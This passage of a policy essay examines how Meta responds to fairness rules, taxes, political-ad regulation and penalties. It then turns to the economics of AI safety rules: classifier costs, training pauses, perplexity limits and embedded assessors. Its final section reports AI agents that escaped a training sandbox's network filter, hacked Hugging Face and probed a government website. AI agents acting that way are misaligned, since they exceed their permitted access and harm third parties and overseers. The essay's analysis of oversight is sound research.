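| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| None | 60–65% |

When there are only two racial groups, variance is the gap between these shares and the eligible ratio, which is about 42% Black. Variance was therefore 1% or 2% with the housing label and roughly 13% to 18% with the employment and credit labels. Using the middle of each range, the housing label lowered the Black share by 19 percentage points and the other labels lowered it by 5.

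Making a quarter of the correction probably costs much less than a quarter of what the full correction would, because the first users to switch are the cheapest. In the earlier example, where the retailer's bids were spread evenly, it would cost about a sixteenth as much. Meta may therefore have extended VRS to two more areas at little cost to itself or to advertisers.

The test used a single ad, which was for neither a job nor a loan, and each copy ran for one day. Imana and colleagues think Meta applies more lenient limits to job and credit ads. Meta may instead aim for the same limits but use software that works more slowly or less well for these ads. Outsiders can't tell, because Meta has not published its targets for them. Imana and colleagues recommend that it do so before claiming to have extended the system.

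Court oversight of Meta's targets for housing ads was due to end in June 2026. Without that oversight, the best available guide to how Meta will treat housing ads is how it treats job and credit ads, which no court checks.

### A new tool that worked like the old one

Before Meta had to correct its audiences, it had to change some of the tools advertisers used to choose them. One was Lookalike Audiences, which found users who resembled the people on a list the advertiser uploaded. In 2019, Meta replaced it with Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit ads. The new tool also found similar users, but without using age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code. It could still use people's online behaviour.

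Sapiezynski and four co-authors tested both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men, had each tool find similar users across the United States, and ran the same ad to both audiences. When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% women and the new tool's was 91.2%. When it contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively.

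Facebook does not report users' race, so the researchers measured each audience's racial makeup indirectly. They gave each tool a list of Black voters from North Carolina, then excluded a second, much longer list of Black voters from the resulting audience. The drop in Facebook's estimate of the ad's reach showed how many people on the second list had been in the audience. They repeated this with a long list of white voters. The new tool's audience included 62% of the Black voters and 12% of the white voters, compared with 61% and 16% for the old tool, so removing the sensitive inputs had not made the audience more balanced.

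In further tests with 20 different starting lists for each race, the new tool was slightly less skewed than the old one. The results on race are only suggestive, because most people in the audiences were on neither long list. The results on sex come directly from Facebook's reports.

The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might. They generated millions of possible email addresses for Facebook staff, 11,000 of which Facebook matched to real accounts, and asked the tool to find people similar to those users. Although the tool ignored sex, a general job ad then went to an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% when the starting list was random.

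Behaviour on Facebook predicts a person's sex well enough that the tool did not need it as an input. Meta's VRS controllers also work without being given anyone's sex, and they rely on the same fact to correct audiences. The researchers did not think Facebook had built the new tool wrongly or broken the settlement, which listed the inputs the tool could use but did not limit how skewed its audiences could be. Facebook probably also kept most of the tool's commercial value, since advertisers use it to find people like their customers.

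The remedy is to regulate the audience instead of the inputs. Sapiezynski and his co-authors argued for this in opposing a rule that the US housing department proposed in 2019, which would have helped companies defend an algorithm by showing that its inputs were not close substitutes for traits such as race. The 2022 settlement, two and a half years after the audit, took the same approach by ending Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and regulating the audience.

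### Adding the cost to the bill

Meta doesn't tell advertisers what VRS costs them, but platforms do itemise some regulatory costs. Several countries impose a digital services tax on the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. The tax is unrelated to fairness, but it is a clear example of a government charging a platform and the platform deciding how to respond.

In 2020, Google began adding a surcharge for ads shown in some of these countries, while Meta absorbed the taxes for much longer. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026) reports that Meta emailed advertisers about new "location fees" starting on 1 July 2026. Showing $100 of ads in Italy now costs $103 before sales tax, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta is passing Europe’s digital taxes directly to advertisers*. The table combines these fees with the rates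 in Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360* and the tax rates in Direct Online Marketing's *Google’s Fees for International Ads Explained* (2026), a guide from an advertising agency.

| Country | Tax in 2026 | Google's surcharge in 2026 | Google's surcharge from January 2027 | Meta's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% | 3% |
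| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Turkey | 5% | 4.5% | 2.25% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Google also lowers its surcharges when the tax falls. It ended its Canadian surcharge in 2025 after Canada dropped its tax, and Turkey's tax drops to 2.5% in 2027.

Google's surcharges nominally pass on all of the tax in Austria and two thirds of it in France. But advertisers can respond by bidding less, so Google may still bear the tax. Suppose every advertiser in Austria has a fixed budget of €105 a month. Without a surcharge, Google collects €105 from each, pays 5% of it in tax and keeps €99.75. With the surcharge, each advertiser buys €100 of ads and pays a €5 fee. Google still collects €105 and, if it owes tax on the fee too, still keeps €99.75. Because all advertisers have cut their spending on ads in the same proportion, each wins the same slots as before at a lower price, and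 Google still bears the tax.

If advertisers instead keep spending €105 on ads and pay the fee on top, they bear the whole tax. According to Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*, the company adds the fee on top of an advertiser's account budget, so an advertiser that does nothing pays more. Advertisers therefore probably bear nearly all of the tax at first, but their share may shrink as they notice the extra cost and lower their budgets.

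Imana and colleagues measured a 12% rise in cost per person under VRS, which is more than twice the highest of these surcharges and much harder for advertisers to see. Direct Online Marketing warns advertisers that their campaign reports omit the surcharges, but invoices list them on separate lines. The cost of VRS is included in the price of the ads. Upturn wants platforms to show advertisers what compliance costs them and to minimize that cost. Meta could print an estimate on each invoice, but it would first have to work out what the ad would have cost without VRS.

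### Ending the product

In the original auction example, the cheapest way to comply with parity was to stop showing the job ad. Google and Meta made a comparable choice in the European Union when they stopped selling political ads there, Google in September 2025 and Meta on 6 October. An EU regulation on political ads took full effect on 10 October. According to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*, it requires platforms to label the ads, disclose who paid for them and how much, and explain how they were targeted. It also limits targeting and requires users' explicit consent for some uses of their data.

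Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) singles out the law's limits on targeting and delivery as a reason for the decision. Meta writes that it could either offer a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users", with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, or stop running these ads. The company has an interest in presenting the law as unworkable, but Google had already made the same decision and given similar reasons.

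Most political ads disappeared after Google and Meta withdrew from political advertising. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) examines Hungary, where advertisers had spent about €10.6 million on political ads on the two platforms in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of it from government-affiliated groups. After the withdrawal, most of the big political advertisers had no active ads or ran ads with much less political content.

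But the ads that got through reached a large audience. The National Resistance Movement, a group with ties to the government at the time, launched 76 Facebook ads for AI-generated videos between 10 October and 4 December 2025. Meta removed 47 of them as political, but 18 of those had already run for at least a week. One advertised video had 28 million views in a country with fewer than 10 million people, while a similar video that the group did not advertise had 28,000.

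By late March 2026, the group had launched 183 such ads, according to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political. It removed ads one at a time and does not seem to have acted against the advertiser, which could resubmit removed ads with small changes. In January 2026, 14 candidates from Fidesz, then the ruling party, ran 181 ads on Facebook, and Meta removed 19, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*.

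Hungary may be an extreme case, because a well-funded government had a strong reason to evade the ban. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) found that only a few hundred ads mentioning the main parties got past the ban in Germany over several months, and few people saw them.

When platforms withdraw from political advertising, honest advertisers lose the most, because they are the ones who stop. Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, calculates that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of this. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the two largest mainstream parties each spent about five times as much as the AfD. Who Targets Me concludes that the withdrawal helped the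 AfD, which relies more on unpaid posts. The spending figures show which parties lost ads they had been using, but not how many votes those ads had been winning them.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) describes European news organisations finding that Meta had removed their ads as well as those of political parties. The public also lost information, because Meta had published the sponsor and the spending for every declared political ad. The regulation was meant to make political advertising more transparent, but it has made the remaining ads harder to trace.

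Liberties recommends that Meta act against repeat offenders as well as individual ads, and that the EU's planned public archive of political ads include those that platforms remove. It also wants national governments to set up working enforcement, which Hungary lacked throughout its 2026 election campaign. Who Targets Me would narrow the regulation to disclosure and advertiser identity checks and drop the additional limits on targeting, but it doubts that Meta and Google would return even then. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting for 4 November to review the rules and make compliance easier.

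### What happened when cities capped delivery fees

Food delivery offers better evidence on what a platform does when a rule cuts its income from one group of customers. Apps such as Uber Eats charge restaurants a commission, often around 30% of the order, and many US cities have capped it, commonly at 15%. On a $30 order, a cut from 30% to 15% costs the platform $4.50. The platform can recover the money by charging diners more, or do less business with capped restaurants.

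*Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2024) simulates commission caps using a model of competing delivery platforms, built from data on orders, fees and which restaurants join which platform. In the simulations, platforms raise the fees they charge diners, and diners order less. Lower commissions also lead more restaurants to join the platforms and to cut their menu prices, which offsets part of the fee increase. Overall, restaurants gain, diners lose, and the total benefit to everyone falls.

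Li and Wang studied 14 US cities that introduced commission caps and found that the caps reduced orders and revenue for the small restaurants they were meant to help, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Online Food Delivery Platforms* (2024). Orders and revenue rose for chains, which still paid the original commission. The likely reason, according to Platform Papers' *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, is that after a cap the platforms became less likely to recommend independent restaurants and promoted chains instead.

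The two studies disagree about whether the capped restaurants came out ahead. Li and Wang found that independents' net profit fell as well, which would take a large loss of orders. A restaurant that spends $9 making a $30 meal keeps $12 after a 30% commission and $16.50 after a 15% one, so the cap would leave it worse off only if it lost more than about 27% of its orders on the app. Restaurants with higher costs would have to lose a larger share. Their findings on orders and recommendations are easier to accept than their finding on profit.

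Like ad platforms, delivery apps decide which businesses a user sees and can favour the more profitable ones without changing a published price. But Facebook's users pay nothing, so Meta can't raise a fee on them and would have to show them more ads instead. Meta's prices also come from an auction, while a delivery company sets its own commission. A commission cap limits what the platform earns, whereas VRS governs who sees an ad without capping the auction price.

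That last difference would shrink if Meta had to pay for part of the correction. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how Meta prices housing, job and credit ads so that it shares the cost with advertisers. Meta would then earn less from these ads than from a retailer's ad in the same slot, just as delivery apps earned less from independent restaurants than from chains. This would give Meta a reason to show these ads less often, so cost sharing would need to come with a minimum number of impressions, or preferably of people reached.

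## When it pays a platform to comply

A platform that bears part of the cost of correcting its ads has a reason to correct as little as it can. How much it corrects depends on how much it stands to lose. For Meta, that amount has ranged from a civil penalty of $115,054 over housing ads to the roughly $200 billion that four states sought over harm to minors.

### The deterrence calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A firm that cares only about profit compares what a rule costs it with what breaking the rule would cost. It complies if

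cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty + other losses avoided

The other losses come from litigation, customers who leave, and tighter rules that regulators may impose later.

Suppose a rule costs a platform $10 million a year, the regulator catches one violation in five, and the fine is $20 million. The expected fine is $4 million, so the platform complies only if complying saves it at least another $6 million. Without those savings, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $50 million or catch more than half of the violations.

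Complying pays when the cost that the platform itself bears is lower than the penalty it expects for violations that somebody can detect. Advertisers seem to pay for much of the correction under Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), and in some models a fair rule even raises the platform's revenue. A platform that meets its target through a loophole, such as showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women, risks no penalty, so the most profitable choice is often the cheapest behaviour that passes the check.

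The calculation leaves out managers who obey the law because it is the law, and staff who want fair ads for their own sake. A firm may therefore comply even when complying is unprofitable by this calculation.

### A penalty of $115,054

Meta's civil penalty in the 2022 housing case was the highest the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the Justice Department. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), about $196 billion of it from advertising. At that rate, Meta takes in the amount of the penalty in less than 20 seconds.

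If a fairness constraint cost Meta 0.1% of its ad revenue, or $196 million a year, that would be about 1,700 times the penalty. Even if Meta were certain to be caught, the penalty alone would give it almost no reason to comply. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the penalty would have to be nearly $2 billion for each year of violation to make compliance pay.

The 0.1% is hypothetical, and VRS may well cost Meta less, since it covers only a few kinds of ad. But even a hundredth of the assumed cost, about $2 million a year, would be 17 times the penalty.

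### Why Meta settled all the same

The penalty was a small part of what Meta risked. The Justice Department alleged disparate impact, meaning that Meta's algorithms had worse effects on some groups, whatever the intent. It also alleged disparate treatment, meaning that Meta deliberately classified users by protected traits and built algorithms that relied on them. At trial, prosecutors could have used Meta's internal documents to show how its algorithms worked, and a judge could have ordered changes that Meta had no part in designing.

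A finding of liability would also have helped other plaintiffs. Meta had faced complaints about discriminatory ads since 2016 and had already settled with Washington state and civil rights groups, according to Reuters. By settling again, it could keep denying wrongdoing.

These risks can outweigh the fine. Suppose, hypothetically, that the correction would cost Meta $20 million a year for four years, or $80 million. Suppose also that a trial would cost $30 million and carry a 5% chance of an order that costs $2 billion. The expected loss from going to trial is then $130 million, so Meta should settle even if the civil penalty is zero.

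The settlement was also cheap for Meta to comply with. Meta designed the remedy, negotiated the targets and proposed the reviewer, and the targets covered only housing ads. Nobody outside Meta knows how it weighed these factors, but its later decisions suggest that it expected VRS to cost little. It extended the system to job and credit ads, and in October 2023 Austin announced that it would also cover housing and job ads in Canada, where the US settlement does not apply.

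Meta's voluntary commitments were looser than its legal ones. Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) named age, sex and estimated race as the focus of its new method, but the VRS its engineers described corrects only for sex and estimated race, the traits in the agreed targets. The Fair Housing Act does not protect age, but leaving out age matters for job ads because US employment law protects workers aged 40 and over.

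### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Meta does not appear to have announced whether VRS has continued since then. In his last update, in December 2023, Austin promised that the reviewer's reports would appear "on an ongoing basis". The Justice Department's case page lists no report after the one for May to August 2024, although reviews every four months should have produced about five more before oversight ended. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan last changed their separate page, the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), in January 2025.

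In November 2026, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, part of its advertising rules, still required advertisers to declare ads for housing, jobs and financial products and to use approved targeting. The rules do not mention VRS, so it is unclear whether the declaration still triggers a correction.

In the tests by Imana and colleagues, the housing label changed the hair-product ad's audience so much that a few pairs of $20 ads should show whether it still does, provided the researchers still have suitable voter lists.

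Federal enforcement had weakened well before June 2026. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority the law permits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation.

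The order does not change the statutes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and private plaintiffs can still rely on that ruling. Federal agencies can still bring disparate-treatment cases, and disparate treatment made up half of the Justice Department's complaint against Meta.

The order may have given platforms a reason to stop correcting for race. Its stated objection to disparate-impact liability is that such liability pushes businesses into racial balancing, and VRS balances audiences by estimated race. No agency appears to have challenged VRS on this ground, but a cautious lawyer at Meta might now see some risk in keeping it as well as in dropping it.

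### Private suits and European regulators

Private suits could cost Meta far more than the 2022 penalty. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman sue over insurance ads that she said Facebook had withheld from her because of her age and sex. California's civil rights law sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation. If 100,000 women each proved one violation, damages would total at least $400 million, more than 3,000 times the 2022 penalty. But plaintiffs suing under that law generally have to prove intentional discrimination, and the court did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated.

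In 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, allowed the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, to proceed with a suit alleging that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users. Cases like this keep some pressure on Meta, though they move slowly and mostly concern ads outside the 2022 settlement.

The Dutch and French equality bodies that ruled against Meta in 2025 cannot fine it, and their non-binding rulings matter mainly as support for later court cases. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $12 billion at Meta's 2025 revenue. The act also requires very large platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, so the Commission could plausibly apply it to job ads. However, the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in April and July 2026 concerned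 children and addictive design.

### What Meta would pay to remove scam ads

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about ads for scams and banned goods. Late in 2024, Meta had projected that such ads would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. In the first half of 2025, according to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion.

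Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, though he did not give a corrected one. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

If the limit worked as Reuters described, the hypothetical fairness constraint costing 0.1% of ad revenue would have required Meta to spend nearly two thirds as much on balanced audiences as it allowed for stopping fraud.

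Meta staff also wrote down something close to the deterrence calculation. They expected fines of up to $1 billion but estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, more than they thought any settlement over scam ads would cost.

That comparison overstates what enforcement would cost, because removing a scam ad does not leave its slot empty. If the scammer bids 5 cents and the next advertiser bids 4, the platform can still sell the slot to the next advertiser. The platform's loss depends on how many bidders remain, since a scam ad with the second-highest bid also raises the price the winner pays. The 0.15% limit is therefore better evidence of Meta's priorities than the $16 billion, provided it was a limit on the cost of enforcement.

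Meta could also reduce its risk without removing most of the scams. In December 2025, Reuters reported that staff had searched Meta's public ad library for terms that regulators and journalists in Japan were likely to use, and had deleted the scam ads they found. Stone replied that deleting these ads removes them from the platforms as well as from the library. But scam ads that regulators and journalists are unlikely to find do just as much harm, and a clean-up based on their likely searches lowers the chance of detection more than it lowers the number of scams.

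Taiwan got a stronger response by requiring platforms to verify advertisers and fining the platforms for individual scam ads. Reuters reported that Meta complied and that scam ads in Taiwan fell sharply, although some of the blocked ads appeared in other countries. Meta had estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and it decided to verify them only where regulators required it.

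### The settlement over minors

In August 2026, Meta settled claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children and teenagers hooked, misled the public about the harm, and collected data on children under 13. The deal with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta denied wrongdoing, as it had in 2022.

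Meta’s settlement is over 12 times the previous record among recent privacy settlements by large technology companies, according to Hong (2026) in *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*. But the legal scholar Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, calculates that it comes to only about 1% of Meta’s expected revenue over the decade. Rossini considers the changes to the product more important than the money.

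Teenagers in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax the limit. Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours, according to PPC Land's close reading of the court documents, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta therefore has a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos, although it may not recommend one to a teenager who has just reached the limit.

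Meta faced a far larger threat before this settlement than it did in 2022. Four states were seeking about $200 billion at trial, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). The guaranteed part of the multistate deal is about $12.2 billion, so by the deterrence calculation, settling was worthwhile if Meta saw at least about a 6% chance of losing the full amount.

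Courts had already ruled against Meta elsewhere, though plaintiffs often get less than they ask for. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, did not block such claims about design. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties for 75,000 violations, or $5,000 each, and a judge added $567 million to repair the harm. Meta is challenging both awards, which total about $440 per New Mexico resident. The multistate deal costs Meta at most about $60 per resident of the participating states. At New Mexico's rate, those states could have won roughly $125 billion.

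The deal's real cost to Meta is also lower than $17.1 billion. The states will classify at least half of the money as restitution, which is generally tax-deductible. Meta pays in instalments over ten years, and Meta (2026) expected to book a legal expense of only about $10 billion. Meta has to pay about $5 billion of the total only if its rivals accept similar limits and some of them make matching payments.

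Meta told investors that its other financial guidance for 2026 was unchanged. That is weak evidence that the product limits cost Meta little, because most of them are not due until late February 2027. Their effect on teenagers' behavior will also come later. The auditor's first public summary was due more than a year after the settlement took effect.

### What produced changes

| Case | What Meta risked | What outsiders could check | What changed |
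|---|---|---|---|
| US housing ads | $115,054 and a trial | Delivery totals for each ad | Meta met every reported target |
| US job and credit ads | No agreed targets to miss | Very little | About a quarter of the correction, in one test |
| Scam ads in most countries | Fines that staff put at up to $1 billion | Meta's public ad library | A reported cap on the cost of enforcement |
| Scam ads in Taiwan | Fines for individual ads | Whether Meta had verified the advertiser | Meta verified advertisers, and scam ads fell sharply |
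| Minors on Facebook and Instagram | About $200 billion sought by four states | Internal data and documents, by an auditor | Default limits, mostly due in 2027 |

The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because they involve the same company, system and period. Meta corrected the hair-product ad's audience far more under the housing label than under the job and credit labels. The housing label had numerical targets, a reviewer and a court behind it, and the others had none. One ad isn't enough to show that enforcement caused the difference, but the result is consistent with the deterrence calculation.

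Large penalties came from laws that count violations separately. The Fair Housing Act allowed one penalty of $115,054, however many people an ad's delivery had excluded. Under New Mexico's law, the penalty was $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million. A penalty that grows with the number of people harmed also rises with the platform's size, and it gives a platform a reason to reduce harm even if it cannot eliminate it.

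The 2022 settlement worked for housing ads even though the fine was trivial, because Meta would have ended up in court if it had missed the targets. The size of the penalty probably matters less when complying costs little and the agreement specifies a measurable result. When complying is expensive, as Meta believed it would be for scam ads, a small penalty has little effect.

The auditor for the settlement over minors will have much better access than Guidehouse, which had no data on real users. The new auditor can examine raw data and internal communications and talk to staff, and it must approve Meta's plans to correct any weaknesses. Meta and the states choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. But the audits last only five years, as Rossini notes, while most of the terms last ten.

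Meta's press release promised an independent foundation for research on social media, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the settlement agreement or the judgment. Meta can drop the foundation without breaking the settlement, and the same is true of its promise to correct ads for age.

Competition also affects whether a platform accepts costly limits. If Instagram closes after two hours, teenagers may switch to TikTok, so Meta would lose their attention and few of them would spend less time online. The settlement addresses this with the conditional $5 billion. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept comparable limits and audits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app, its night-time block grows from six hours to nine, and both last ten years instead of five. Calvert points out that limits on rivals would reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage, so Meta has its own reason to want them.

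The 2022 settlement applied only to Meta, so each employer or landlord who moves to Google to avoid VRS makes the correction more expensive for Meta. A rule that covered every large advertising platform would remove that reason for Meta to weaken the correction.

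## What this suggests about safety rules for AI developers

Rules that make AI developers spend more on safeguards or release models later, like fairness rules for ads, require companies to give up profit to protect people who mostly do not pay them. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers respond to such rules as advertising platforms do, so any lesson drawn from ads is an inference from similar incentives. Costs are the easiest place to start, because AI developers have published some of theirs.

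### What safeguards cost, and who pays

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens conversations with classifiers, smaller models that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers found that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model, assuming an efficient set-up. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

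A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a version that needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. A simple detector reads the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computing. If the previous generation added the full 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%. In its first week of real use, it refused 0.05% of queries. This rate is not directly comparable to the earlier refusal figure, which counts only additional refusals and counts them per conversation.

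The refusals burden users, probably most often people such as biologists who ask harmless questions close to a forbidden topic. Anthropic pays for the extra computing first. With a fixed number of chips, a computing overhead of 23.7% means it can serve 19% fewer queries, so customers may get slower answers or tighter limits at the same price. Similarly, a landlord under Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) spends the same $20 and reaches fewer people.

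Whether a developer can raise its prices instead depends on its rivals. Suppose it charges $10 for a service that uses $6 of computing. The first classifiers would add $1.42 to its costs, cutting its margin from $4 to $2.58. If every developer had to run them, prices could rise by close to $1.42, but a developer running them alone would have to absorb most of the cost or lose customers. The second version would add only 5 cents, which would matter little in either case.

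Anthropic paid for the computing that the first version used, and it developed a cheaper version within about a year. Advertisers pay for much of VRS, and Meta does not appear to have adopted cheaper designs such as splitting budgets. This fits the idea that companies mainly cut the costs they bear themselves, but two cases are weak evidence.

The largest burdens OpenAI reports from its safety measures fall on its own research. In July 2026, its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and began monitoring its more capable models whenever they use tools in this stage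 of training or in tests. Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing it covers. Most of that computing serves no customer, so OpenAI cannot bill anyone for it directly. OpenAI does not quantify the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that its tighter security has also caused.

A second pause began in late September and ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 20 September, an agent in training that was restricted to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The company's leaders later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

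A developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing for research would waste about $190 million if all of it stood idle for a week. In practice, the developer could lower that cost by using some of the chips to serve customers or run safety tests, but the cost would rise if a rival released a better model in the meantime. Investors would bear most of the cost, users would get the next model later, and rivals would gain.

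### Limiting one measure of capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p each time, then over N words

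loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always assigns the correct word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's model.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea a week later. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their proposal does not include an initial limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

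Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in early December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, so a perplexity limit would have treated them as equals, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

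A perplexity limit restricts one route to a capable model and leaves the others open. Facebook's 2019 settlement over ads had a similar weakness, because it restricted a tool's inputs but left the audiences almost as skewed as before. The 2022 settlement instead set targets for the audience.

The equivalent for AI would be a target for the danger itself, or for people's ability to control it. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But developers have no agreed unit for how well they can monitor a model, whereas anyone can count how many women saw an ad. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a start by reporting how well the company oversees its own AI agents.

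A developer could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model can be very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give every such word a probability of one in a billion. Those words would add about 0.1 to the loss and raise perplexity by roughly 10%, so the model would look weaker than it is. This improves the score without serving the rule's purpose, as showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women does under VRS.

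If each developer also scores its models on its own test text, a perplexity of 4 at one company may not mean the same as a 4 at another. An outside assessor could hold a common, secret test text, which would help with this problem but not with the missing Z.

Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good, though less than other proposals, and that a number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. A commenter from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, prefers it to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the comment and Pachocki's admission that publishing the scores helps competitors see where OpenAI stands.

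### What an assessor can see

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of its computing that a developer spends on making models more capable. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. A developer could evade the cap by relabelling capability research as safety research, so they also want an independent auditor to verify each company's figures.

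How much an auditor achieves depends on what it can see. Guidehouse, the reviewer for Meta's 2022 settlement, could confirm Meta's arithmetic but not the counts behind it. AI developers have offered much more access, according to two announcements from autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it can see | Who controls what it publishes | What backs it |
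|---|---|---|---|
| Guidehouse at Meta | Totals that Meta supplies | The settlement requires regular reviews | Numerical targets and a court |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much the same as an employee | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | A voluntary arrangement |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential matter and ask for delays | Voluntary agreements |

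METR has good access, which Guidehouse lacked, but no court backs its work as one backed Guidehouse's. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave, and a bank can't do that to its examiners. METR also has no agreed target to check Anthropic against. If it found that Anthropic's monitoring was poor, it could publish the finding, but any response would be up to Anthropic, its customers and the press.

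Better access still matters a great deal, because an assessor inside a company can notice things that nobody thought to report, such as a safeguard that staff have switched off to save time. Outsiders without access sometimes find problems too, as Imana and colleagues did with Meta's ads. In September 2026, Transluce reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Associated Press reported it (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Two months later, Transluce was one of OpenAI's four assessors. It now has better information, but its agreement with OpenAI may make its later reports less critical.

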